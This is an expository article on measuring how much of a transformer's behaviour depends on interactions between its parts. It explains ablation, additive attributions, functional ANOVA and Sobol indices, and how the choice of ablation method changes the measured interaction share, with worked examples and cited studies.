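# Measuring how much of a neural network's behaviour depends on interactions between its parts

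## Why the effects of separate parts may not add up

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers often divide a network into parts, score each part by how much it contributes to some behaviour, and treat the list of scores as a description of the whole. Adding up the scores is correct only if each part contributes the same amount whatever the other parts are doing. If one part's contribution depends on another, the two interact, and separate scores leave something out. Researchers can define and measure the size of this omission.

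### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the steps between a model's input and its output. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by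 a second matrix. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that appears in many of these studies, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes the parts as reading from it and writing to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the sum into logits.

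A part can be an attention head, an MLP, a single neuron inside an MLP, or a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is a direction in the network's activations that a second, smaller network has learned to detect. Any unit can count as a part here if we can switch it off separately.

### Switching parts off and reading a score

To ablate a part, or switch it off, the experimenter replaces its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and then runs the rest of the computation. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that this does not really remove the part, since later parts still receive an input, often one unlike those they receive in normal use. The experimenter therefore measures the effect of replacing the part's output in one particular way.

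Measuring an effect requires a numerical score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The paper's score for this behaviour was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

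Suppose an experimenter fixes an input, a set of n parts, a way of ablating them and a behaviour score. A mask is a string of n ones and zeros, with a one for each part that stays on and a zero for each part that is ablated. Running the network with a given mask produces one score, so the masked network is a function g from masks to numbers. The all-ones mask gives the score of the intact network. Shah and colleagues set up the problem this way, as do Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. A full table of g has 2ⁿ rows. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small that is about 2 × 10⁴³, too many to run, so any usable account of the parts has to be a simpler function that approximates g.

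### What an additive account claims

The simplest candidate is a constant plus one fixed contribution for each part that stays on:

g(m) ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the mask leaves part i on and 0 if it ablates it, and wᵢ is the contribution of part i. This is a strong claim, because it requires that ablating part i lower the score by wᵢ whichever other parts are on or off. If it holds, n + 1 numbers can replace a table of 2ⁿ scores.

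Direct logit attribution is one of two common methods that produce contributions of this form. The final vector is a sum of the parts' outputs and the unembedding is linear, so multiplying each part's output by the unembedding gives that part's direct contribution to a logit. One obstacle is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the unembedding by a factor that depends on all the parts together. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) holds that factor at its value in the original run, and the contributions then approximately reconstruct the logit.

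That reconstruction describes a single run and does not predict the effect of ablation, because ablating an early part changes what later parts compute. Suppose an early part adds 3 to a logit and a later part, responding to it, subtracts 3. Direct logit attribution assigns +3 to the early part and −3 to the later one. But if we ablate the early part, the later part no longer subtracts 3, so the logit does not change. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this kind of erasure in a four-layer transformer and shows that it makes the method misleading.

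Leave-one-out ablation directly measures the effect of ablating each part alone. The experimenter ablates one part, records the drop from the intact network's score, and restores the part before ablating the next. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the single-head version as frequent practice in interpretability. An experimenter who sums these drops to predict the effect of ablating several parts together is treating the effects as additive.

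Shah and colleagues tested such predictions on an image classifier with 22,720 parts, ablating a random 5% of them at a time. Predictions from leave-one-out drops had an average correlation of 0.34 with the true scores, while predictions from contributions fitted by regression to 100,000 random ablations reached 0.65. Both methods are additive, so much of the leave-one-out error came from a poor choice of contributions. The remaining error is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of real interactions with noise from estimating so many contributions from a limited number of runs.

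### Why adding vectors does not make effects add

Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads as "independent and additive", and this is exactly true of the vectors that the heads in one layer write. But the parts in later layers respond non-linearly to the sum of those vectors, so the heads' effects on the output need not add up.

The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* describes the effect of adding a vector to the residual stream partway up the network. Every later layer then receives a different input, which changes its output through the MLP's non-linear function, normalisation, and attention to other positions. As a result, the final vector is not the original final vector plus the added one. The note also points out that one can write the activations of a network with no residual stream as the same kind of weighted sum of layer outputs, so being able to write activations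 this way guarantees very little.

Ma and colleagues prove that an additive account is exact if, over all the states that the masks produce, everything between the chosen parts and the behaviour score acts as a constant plus a weighted sum.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show that a simple function applied later in the network can stop the effects of two parts from adding up. Two attention heads, A and B, each add 1 to a stream that holds a single number, x, when they are on, so x is 0, 1 or 2. The model has three versions, which differ only in how a later unit computes the behaviour score from x. Each version uses ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the unit computes ReLU(x), the score equals x, so the two effects add. If it computes ReLU(x − 1), the score is 1 only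 when both heads are on, which is a logical AND. If it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the score is 1 when at least one head is on, which is a logical OR.

### Three examples with two parts

Two parts have only four possible masks, so the whole function fits in a small table. In the tables below, the last column is the intact score minus the leave-one-out drop of each ablated part.

Here is AND:

| A | B | Score | Predicted from single ablations |
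|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Ablating either A or B alone lowers performance by 1. Leave-one-out ablation therefore finds both parts, but their measured effects add up to 2 for a behaviour that contributes only 1, because the method counts the same loss twice. The two drops also don't show that each part is useless without the other. This is an example of synergy, in which parts achieve together what none achieves alone.

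OR fails in a more dangerous way:

| A | B | Score | Predicted from single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two parts are redundant when ablating either one alone changes nothing, so that each scores 0, but ablating both eliminates the behaviour. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that detects French, which will still recognise a long French sentence after any one word is swapped for an English one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup part can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one on every measurement taken from that part in the intact network. A score of 0 can therefore mean either that a part is irrelevant or that it is redundant.

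Real networks show similar patterns, though some of the evidence is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the naming task well when they ablated any single MLP after the first layer, but failed when they ablated all of those MLPs together. This suggests redundancy, but eleven small drops could also add up to a failure. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects distinguishes these explanations. Gong and colleagues made this comparison in the same task for the heads that write the correct name and their backup heads. They found that ablating the heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations.

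The last example is XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which the toy model produces if the later unit computes ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

| A | B | Score | Predicted from single ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When the score is the XOR of parts A and B and both are on, ablating either one raises the score by 1. Leave-one-out ablation therefore makes both parts look harmful and predicts a score of 2 with both off, but the true score is 0. MacLeod and colleagues observe that in XOR even the sign of one part's effect depends on the state of the other. A lowers the score when B is on and raises it when B is off. Choosing different contributions does not help, because A's effect averaged over the two states of B is zero, and the best additive model predicts ½ for all four on/off combinations, which is wrong by ½ each time.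 For AND and OR, a contribution of ½ per part at least gets the direction of the effect right.

The interaction between A and B is the drop from ablating both parts minus the sum of the two single drops. It measures the failure of additivity in each table, and is −1 for AND, +1 for OR and +2 for XOR. For any additive function it is 0. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) computes the same difference for one attention head and one MLP in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reports values too large to neglect in the three cases it examines.

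Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare breaking one part of a working run with restoring one part of a broken run. Restoring A or B alone reveals both parts of an OR and neither part of an AND, the reverse of what ablating one part reveals. With two parts, the two procedures together cover all four masks, but with 144 heads they cover only 290 of about 10⁴³. Ablating a whole group at once adds one more mask, and the resulting drop can be compared with the sum of the drops from ablating each part alone. MacLeod and colleagues caution that a match can mean either that the group has no interactions or that its interactions cancel.

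### A question of measurement

An auditor who finds nothing alarming in any single part of a model, and concludes that the whole model behaves acceptably, is assuming that the effects of the parts add up. The auditor therefore needs to know how much of the model's behaviour is left out when those effects are simply added together.

A non-linear network will nearly always have some interactions between its parts, so it is more useful to measure how large they are. Their measured size depends on the choice of parts, ablation and behaviour score. For example, if one treats parts A and B as a single part, their interaction is no longer counted, because any function of one on/off switch is additive.

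How the ablation is done matters just as much. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares zeroing a head's own output with zeroing the corresponding numbers just after the layer has mixed its heads together. The effects measured by the two methods were essentially uncorrelated (0.057), and the five most important heads under one method were all different from the five under the other.

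*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that how closely effects added up varied between kinds of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. For one kind, the effect of ablating a group of ten heads together was 0.963 times the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone, which is close to additive. For two other kinds, it was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum.

Once those choices are fixed, a single number, the interaction share, can summarise the table of masks. To compute it, we draw masks at random, keeping each part on with the same probability, and measure the variance of the behaviour score. The interaction share is the fraction of this variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained. It is 0 when the parts' effects add up, and 1 for XOR when each part is on half the time.

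## Splitting the variance into single effects and interactions

The interaction share comes from a general way of writing a function of several random inputs as a sum. When the inputs are independent, the function equals a constant plus one term for each input, one for each pair, one for each triple and so on, and the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the function. Statisticians call this decomposition the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948, and Ilya Sobol' reached it by a different route in 1969, according to *Higher order Sobol' indices* (2013).

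Here the function is the behaviour score g, and its inputs are the switches of a random mask. Each switch is independently on with retention probability p.

### Building the terms

The constant, g₀, is the average score over all random masks. To get the term for part i, we hold its switch at mᵢ, average the score over the states of all the other parts, and subtract g₀:

gᵢ(mᵢ) = E[g | mᵢ] − g₀

For a pair, we hold both switches, average over the rest, and subtract what the smaller terms already account for:

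gᵢⱼ(mᵢ, mⱼ) = E[g | mᵢ, mⱼ] − gᵢ(mᵢ) − gⱼ(mⱼ) − g₀

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give the same recursive rule for a set S of any size:

gₛ = E[g | mₛ] − Σ gₜ

Here mₛ stands for the switches in S, and the sum runs over every proper subset T of S. If S contains all n parts, there is nothing left to average over, so E[g | mₛ] equals g. Moving the sum to the other side then shows that g is the sum of all 2ⁿ terms.

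*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) also gives the solution to this recursion. Each term is an alternating sum of averages, and the term for a pair is E[g | mᵢ, mⱼ] − E[g | mᵢ] − E[g | mⱼ] + E[g].

### Why the variances add up

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own switches, whatever the state of the others. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) points out that this follows by induction on the size of the set. For a single part, the average of gᵢ is E[g] − g₀, which is 0. For a larger set S, we average the defining equation over mⱼ for any part j in S. Because the switches are independent, E[g | mₛ] becomes the average score given only the other switches in S. The subtracted terms that involve j average to zero by the induction hypothesis, since they belong to smaller sets. The other subtracted terms add up to that same average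 score, so the difference is zero.

It follows that any two different terms are uncorrelated. If S and T are different sets, one of them contains a part that the other lacks. Say that S contains j and T does not. When we average the product gₛgₜ over mⱼ, gₜ stays constant and gₛ averages to zero, so the product does too. If we now square g − g₀ and take the average, all the cross terms drop out:

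V = Σ Vₛ

V is the variance of the score, Vₛ is the variance of gₛ, and the sum runs over the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of parts.

Both steps need independent switches. Ferrere and colleagues note that with dependent inputs, some of the terms are correlated and the formula with conditional averages no longer isolates pure interactions. As an extreme case, suppose every mask either keeps both A and B or ablates both. The AND of A and B then equals half of A plus half of B on every mask that occurs, so there is no interaction to find. Experimenters who draw their own masks can avoid this by tossing a separate coin for each part. Always ablating exactly ten parts would make the switches slightly dependent, because if one part is off, the others are slightly more likely to be on.

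### First-order indices, total indices and the share

Dividing each Vₛ by V gives fractions that add up to 1. The first-order index of part i is Vᵢ/V, the fraction of variance due to that part's own term. Its total index is the sum of Vₛ/V over every set S that contains i. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) traces the first-order index to Sobol' and the total index to a 1996 paper by Homma and Saltelli.

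A part can have a first-order index of 0 and still matter a great deal. When the score is the XOR of two parts and p = ½, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. A total index of 0, by contrast, means that switching the part on or off doesn't change the score under any mask. This is because a total index, before division by V, is the variance that remains on average once we know every other input, a fact that Hoyt and Owen (2023) use in *Mean dimension of radial basis functions*.

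The interaction share is what the first-order indices leave over:

interaction share = 1 − Σ Vᵢ/V

This agrees with the definition of the share as the fraction of variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained, because the best additive model is g₀ + Σ gᵢ. Its error is the sum of the terms for two or more parts. Those terms are uncorrelated with every function of a single switch, so any change to the additive model can only increase its squared error.

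A function of one switch has only two values, so each gᵢ is a constant plus a contribution wᵢmᵢ, where

wᵢ = E[g | mᵢ = 1] − E[g | mᵢ = 0]

The best contribution for a part is therefore its average effect over random states of the other parts. A leave-one-out drop is the part's effect when all the others are on. The two can differ widely when parts interact, which is one reason Shah and colleagues predicted random ablations better with fitted contributions than with leave-one-out drops.

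### A worked example with three parts

Let g = m₁ + m₂m₃ and p = ½, so all eight masks are equally likely. Part 1 acts alone, and parts 2 and 3 form an AND. The score is 0 on three masks, 1 on four and 2 on one, so its average is 3/4. The average of its square is 1, so the variance is 1 − 9/16 = 7/16.

When part 1 is on, the average score is 5/4, and when it is off, the average is 1/4. So g₁ is +1/2 or −1/2, with variance 1/4. For part 2, the averages are 1 and 1/2, so g₂ is +1/4 or −1/4, with variance 1/16. Part 3 has the same values as part 2.

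When parts 2 and 3 are both on, the average score is 3/2. Subtracting their single effects and the overall average gives 3/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 3/4 = 1/4. The same calculation gives 1/4 when both are off and −1/4 when only one is on, so the variance of g₂₃ is 1/16. The remaining terms are 0 because part 1 does not interact with anything.

| Term | Values | Variance | Fraction of total |
|---|---|---|---|
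| g₁ | ±1/2 | 4/16 | 4/7 |
| g₂ | ±1/4 | 1/16 | 1/7 |
| g₃ | ±1/4 | 1/16 | 1/7 |
| g₂₃ | ±1/4 | 1/16 | 1/7 |

The first-order indices are 4/7, 1/7 and 1/7, and the interaction share is 1/7. The total indices are 4/7, 2/7 and 2/7, because the variance of g₂₃ counts towards both part 2 and part 3.

Adding up g₀, g₁, g₂ and g₃ gives the best additive model, −¼ + m₁ + ½m₂ + ½m₃, which is off by ¼ on every mask. Leave-one-out ablation would assign a contribution of 1 to each part and predict a score of −1 with every part off, but the true score is 0.

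The interaction share is a fraction of the total variance, so it also depends on parts outside the interaction. On its own, the AND of parts 2 and 3 has a share of 1/3. Adding part 1 lowers this to 1/7, and if part 1 contributed 10 instead of 1, the share would be about 0.0025, even though the AND stays the same.

### Mean dimension

A related summary is the mean dimension, the average number of parts in a term when each term counts in proportion to its variance. *Pre-integration via Active Subspaces* (2022) writes it as

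ν = Σ |S| Vₛ / V

where |S| is the number of parts in S. It is 1 for an additive function and can be as high as n. It also equals the sum of the total indices, because the variance of a pair's term counts towards two total indices, that of a triple's term towards three, and so on. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* credits this identity to Liu and Owen (2006) and points out its practical value: n total indices are enough to summarise 2ⁿ − 1 variances. In the worked example, ν = 4/7 + 2/7 + 2/7 = 8/7.

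Here ν − 1 equals the interaction share, but in general it does not. Subtracting 1 from the formula gives

ν − 1 = Σ (|S| − 1) Vₛ / V

In ν − 1, where ν is the mean dimension, the variance of a pair's term counts once, that of a triple's term twice, and that of a four-part term three times. The interaction share counts each of these variances only once, so the two quantities are equal only when all interactions are pairwise, and otherwise ν − 1 is larger. Hoyt and Owen therefore state the relation as a bound: if the mean dimension is at most 1 + ε, the best additive function leaves at most a fraction ε of the variance unexplained.

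The interaction share of the variance can be well below ν − 1. Suppose the score is 1 when an odd number of three parts are on and 0 otherwise. If each part is on independently with probability p = ½, all the variance is in the three-part term, so the share is 1 and ν − 1 is 2.

Mean dimension is also useful because some results are known about how it grows with the number of inputs. Hoyt and Owen cite their earlier work on functions that apply a single non-linear function to a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs. If the non-linear function has a bounded slope, the mean dimension stays bounded however many inputs there are. If it has jumps, the mean dimension can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. A unit that takes the sum of many heads' outputs as its input has a similar form, although on/off switches are not normally distributed.

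### The Walsh–Fourier form for on/off masks

With on/off switches, a single number describes each term. We know that gₛ averages to zero over each of its switches. The only functions of one switch that average to zero are multiples of mᵢ − p, so gₛ must be a multiple of the product of mᵢ − p over all the parts in S. Ma and colleagues rescale each factor to have variance 1:

uᵢ = (mᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

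If uₛ is the product of these factors over S, then gₛ = cₛuₛ, where cₛ = E[g·uₛ], and the variance Vₛ is cₛ².

At p = ½, uᵢ is +1 when part i is on and −1 when it is off, so the product uₛ is +1 if an even number of the parts in S are off and −1 if an odd number are. The numbers cₛ are called the Walsh–Fourier coefficients of g. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for interactions among words, training examples and attention heads. It uses the opposite sign convention, which flips the sign of cₛ when S has an odd number of parts but leaves every variance the same.

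### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues apply this form to sparse-autoencoder features. They define the SAE Additivity Residual of order r, or SARᵣ, as the fraction of the score's variance that remains after fitting the best model with terms for sets of up to r parts. SAR₁ is what remains after the best additive model. The definition makes sense for any way of drawing masks. Their Theorem 1 shows what it measures when each part stays on independently with probability p:

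SAR₁ = (1/V) Σ [p(1 − p)]^|S| · (E[Δₛg])²

The sum runs over all sets of two or more parts. Each term in it is Vₛ, so SAR₁ is the interaction share.

Δₛg is the interaction within S while the parts outside S are held fixed. For a pair, it is the score with both parts on, minus the two scores with only one on, plus the score with neither on. This is the earlier comparison of joint and single drops with its sign reversed. For larger sets, it is the corresponding alternating sum over all 2^|S| states of the set.

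The expectation E averages Δₛg over random states of the parts outside S. The average is then squared, so opposite effects can cancel before squaring. For example, if a third part determines whether two others show synergy or an equal amount of redundancy, the pair's average interaction at p = ½ is 0, and the variance appears in the term for all three parts instead.

Squaring removes the sign of an interaction, so the interaction share of the variance does not distinguish synergy from redundancy. For example, at p = ½ the AND and the OR of two parts both have an interaction share of 1/3.

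The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single switch, and it appears once for each part in the set. At p = ½ it is 1/4, so the squared average interaction is multiplied by 1/16 for a pair and by 1/64 for a triple. The factor is smaller for other values of p, which is one of several reasons the share depends on the retention probability.

To prove this, we fix the parts outside S and average g·uₛ over the switches in S. Each switch is on with probability p, in which case uᵢ = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), so it contributes a factor of √(p(1 − p)). A switch that is off contributes the same factor with a minus sign. The average is therefore the alternating sum Δₛg times one factor of √(p(1 − p)) for each part in S. Averaging this over the parts outside S gives cₛ, and squaring cₛ gives Vₛ.

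In the worked example, Δ₂₃g is 1 whether part 1 is on or off, and every other interaction is 0. The theorem gives (1/16)/(7/16) = 1/7, as before.

The higher residuals show how much of the interaction share comes from pairs. Pairwise terms explain SAR₁ − SAR₂ of the variance, and Ma and colleagues call this difference divided by SAR₁ the pairwise share. Adding 1 to the sum of the residuals gives the mean dimension: ν = 1 + SAR₁ + SAR₂ + … + SARₙ₋₁. This works because the variance of a k-part term appears k times in the sum, once in the initial 1 and once in each residual from SAR₁ to SARₖ₋₁.

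### When k parts must all be on

Suppose the score is 1 if all of k parts are on and 0 otherwise, and p = ½. Since mᵢ = (1 + uᵢ)/2, the score is

g = Π (1 + uᵢ)/2 = 2⁻ᵏ Σ uₛ

Multiplying out the product gives every set S exactly once, including the empty set, and always with the coefficient 2⁻ᵏ. All 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets therefore have the same variance. Only k of them are single parts, so

interaction share = 1 − k/(2ᵏ − 1)

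If all the single effects and interactions have equal variance, the interactions' share of the total is 1/3 for two parts, 4/7 for three, 11/15 for four and about 0.99 for ten. For three parts, the mean dimension ν is 12/7, so ν − 1 is 5/7. This is larger than the interaction share of 4/7 because ν − 1 counts the three-way interaction twice.

The same formula holds when any one of k parts is enough, because swapping on and off turns an OR into one minus an AND, and at p = ½ this leaves all the variances unchanged. Ten parts that are each sufficient alone therefore also have an interaction share of about 0.99.

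Such a behaviour can still be hard to see in a larger network. With ten redundant parts, only one mask in 1,024 makes the score drop, so the score's variance is about 0.001. If another part independently adds 1 to the score, the share of the total variance due to interactions falls from 0.99 to about 0.004.

### Möbius terms, Shapley indices and Wick products

Several other measures of interaction use the same differences Δₛg but treat the remaining parts differently. They can give quite different numbers for the same network.

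Möbius terms measure Δₛg at a single reference mask. Fumagalli and colleagues describe two versions, one with all parts outside S off and one with all of them on. For a single part, the all-on version is the leave-one-out drop. In the all-off version, the score at any mask is the sum of the terms for all sets whose parts are all on in that mask. Small sets need few runs (four for a pair), but the squared terms do not add up to the variance of the score.

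*Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) compares this kind of anchored decomposition with the ANOVA. Any function of an on/off mask is a polynomial in which no switch appears with a power above 1, and a theorem by Fumagalli and colleagues implies that the Hoeffding–Sobol (ANOVA) terms of such a function are anchored terms whose reference point is the average input. Here the average input has every switch set to p. A non-linear network run with every part at strength p generally gives a score different from the polynomial's value at that point, so estimating these terms requires averaging over many masks.

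The Shapley interaction index averages Δₛg over all states of the other parts, giving the same total weight to each possible number of active parts. Independent masks weight these states very differently. For a pair among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, random masks at p = ½ usually leave between 59 and 83 of the other 142 heads on. For a single part, the index is the Shapley value, which divides each Möbius term equally among the parts involved. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with everything off, whether or not the parts interact.

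The Wick-product decomposition measures interaction at one given input. The original version applies only to a product of variables. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, extended it to arbitrary functions at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For a function f of two inputs with the values x and y, the interaction is

f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + 2E[f(X, Y′)] − E[f(X, Y)]

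In the formula, X and Y are random inputs drawn jointly, and Y′ is a draw of the second input that is independent of X. When f is the product xy, the formula equals (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) minus the covariance of X and Y. If the inputs are independent, its last two terms combine into E[f], and the whole formula becomes the Hoeffding–Sobol term for the pair, evaluated at x and y.

MacLeod and colleagues prove that the interaction term for the full set of inputs averages to zero over the input distribution. To measure the overall size of such interactions, we therefore have to square the term before averaging, which gives Vₛ when the inputs are independent. The term's value at a single input can also be unrepresentative. On masks, the term for a pair is E[Δᵢⱼg](mᵢ − p)(mⱼ − p). At p = 0.9, this is 0.01 times the average interaction E[Δᵢⱼg] when both parts are on and 0.81 times when both are off.

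The AND of three parts at p = ½ shows how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | Part 1 | Parts 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius term, other parts off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Möbius term, other parts on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Wick term, all parts on | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Wick term, only part 1 off | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Fraction of variance | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

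In the all-off Möbius terms, the AND is purely a three-part interaction. But single parts account for 3/7 of its variance, pairs for another 3/7, and the triple for 1/7. Both descriptions are correct because the Möbius terms describe what happens when parts are added to a network with everything off, while the variances describe how well one could predict the score across random masks.

Measuring the interaction share requires comparing the additive model's predictions with the network's actual scores. Scores for single parts and pairs cannot replace this comparison. Ma and colleagues point out that the coefficients of a model fitted up to some order do not determine the variance above that order. Two networks can therefore have identical best additive models and very different interaction shares.

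## Choosing the parts, the ablation and the score

An interaction share depends on the experiment as much as on the network. The experimenter decides which units to switch off, what to replace them with, how often to replace them, which number to read from the output and how to combine prompts. Changing one of these choices can move the share from 5% to 82% in the same network.

### Which units count as parts

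Dividing a network into ten coarse parts gives only 1,024 masks, so an experimenter can run every one. Fine parts, such as heads, neurons or SAE features, locate a behaviour more precisely but give too many masks to run them all.

Merging two interacting parts hides their interaction. In the earlier example m₁ + m₂m₃, controlling parts 2 and 3 with one switch lowers the interaction share at p = ½ from 1/7 to 0.

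Coarser parts can also give a larger share. In the score m₁(m₂ + m₃), part 1 acts as a gate for the other two. With three separate switches and p = ½, the share is 1/4. If one switch controls parts 2 and 3, the score becomes twice the AND of the two switches, and the share rises to 1/3. Merging parts 2 and 3 hides no interaction, because they did not interact with each other. The share rises because their interactions with the gate are now added before squaring, while the gate's own effect stays the same.

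The estimated share also depends on the number of parts. Ma and colleagues varied how many SAE features they switched on and off in Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model, and left all other features on. Going from 6 features to 20 raised the estimated share from 0.046 to 0.087 on a number-comparison task and from 0.055 to 0.069 on the naming task. They treat each set of features as a different explanation, so the estimates need not converge on one true value. The choice of directions also affects the share, which was lower for SAE features than for rotated directions spanning the same space.

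Two studies of attention heads may also differ in what they replace. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced what each head takes from the image but not what it takes from the text. Other experimenters replace a part's whole output, either at every token or only at the last one.

Finally, the experimenter must decide what to do with whatever lies outside the chosen parts. Ma and colleagues hold it fixed, including the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the all-ones mask gives the original network. One could instead rebuild the activation from the kept features alone. The all-ones mask would then give the network running on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which may behave differently from the original.

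### What replaces an ablated part

| Ablation | Replacement for the part's output | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Needs no data, but zero may be far from any normal output |
| Mean | The part's average output over many prompts | Keeps what all prompts share, but the average may itself be an output the part never produces |
| Resampled | The part's output on a random prompt | A real output, but one that may contradict the current prompt |
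| Counterfactual | The part's output on an edited prompt, for example with other names | Changes little except the information under study, but someone must design the edits |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | Limits side effects, but needs an optimisation for each part |
| Matched donor | The part's output on a similar prompt | Usually fits the other activations better, but may keep some of the information |

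In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later parts need. Spoofing inserts false information, so later parts may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a contradictory mixture unlike anything in training.

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing. It replaces a part's output with the constant that keeps the ablated network's outputs closest to the intact network's, found by gradient descent starting from the mean. This provably does the least damage of any replacement chosen independently of the prompt, so any extra damage from zeroing, mean ablation or resampling must come from spoofing. On the naming task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much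 as resampling. Most of the damage those three methods measured on this task was therefore an effect of the replacement.

These figures are for single parts, but spoofing should affect the interaction share too, because whether a replacement contradicts the other parts depends on which of them are on. Suppose two heads both pass on the name "Mary". If we replace one head's output with its output on a prompt about Anna, later parts receive two names. If we replace both heads' outputs with their outputs on that prompt, later parts receive one consistent wrong name. If we use a different prompt for each head, they receive two wrong names. Anyone who resamples therefore also has to decide whether all ablated parts share a donor prompt.

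Resampling also adds randomness that can look like interaction. For example, a network might have a single part that contributes 1 when on and +1 or −1 with equal probability when ablated. The score's variance is 3/4, and the best prediction from the switch has a mean squared error of 1/2. The apparent interaction share is therefore 2/3, although there is no second part to interact with. Averaging over many donors for each mask, or fixing each part's donor in advance, removes this error.

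Milder ablations tend to give smaller shares, so a low share may partly reflect a mild ablation. If the later computation is smooth, multiplying every replacement's distance from the original output by t < 1 scales single effects roughly by t and pairwise interactions roughly by t². The share is computed from squared effects, so it falls roughly in proportion to t², and halving the distance should cut a small share to about a quarter. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed feature's contribution, the share fell in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour.

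### Swapping compared with zeroing

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) applied two kinds of ablation to the same parts and compared the results. They call the method Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD). The parts are the attention and the MLP of each layer, 24 in total for GPT-2 small. They intervened only at the last token. The score Y is a logit difference, as in the naming task.

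For each prompt they either set the part's output to zero or swap in its output from a matched donor. The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar in score and in the size of each layer's direct contribution to the logits. Each intervention gives an index:

S_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

S_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y))

The 2 in 2 Var(Y) comes from the total index. If we redraw one input independently and keep the others fixed, the average squared change in the score is twice the variance that remains when we know the other inputs. With independent inputs, dividing this average by 2 Var(Y) would therefore give exactly the total index. But IGSD uses the variance over prompts rather than masks, and it has no matching first-order index, so it does not give an interaction share. It is useful here for showing how much depends on the replacement.

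The signed difference δ = S_swap − S_zero compares the two. Guo and colleagues interpret a positive δ as a sign that the part carries content specific to the prompt, and a negative δ as a sign that later computation relies on the part's usual output, whatever the prompt.

On CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, swapping the output of the MLP in layer 0 (the first layer) had the largest effect of all 24 parts. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the output from a donor prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from 1st place to 95th. Over 500 pairs of prompts, this MLP had a swap index of 0.181, which was 2.31 times its zero index, so δ was 0.103. It ranked much lower on standard scores: 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct logit attribution and 13th by AtP*, a gradient-based approximation to patching.

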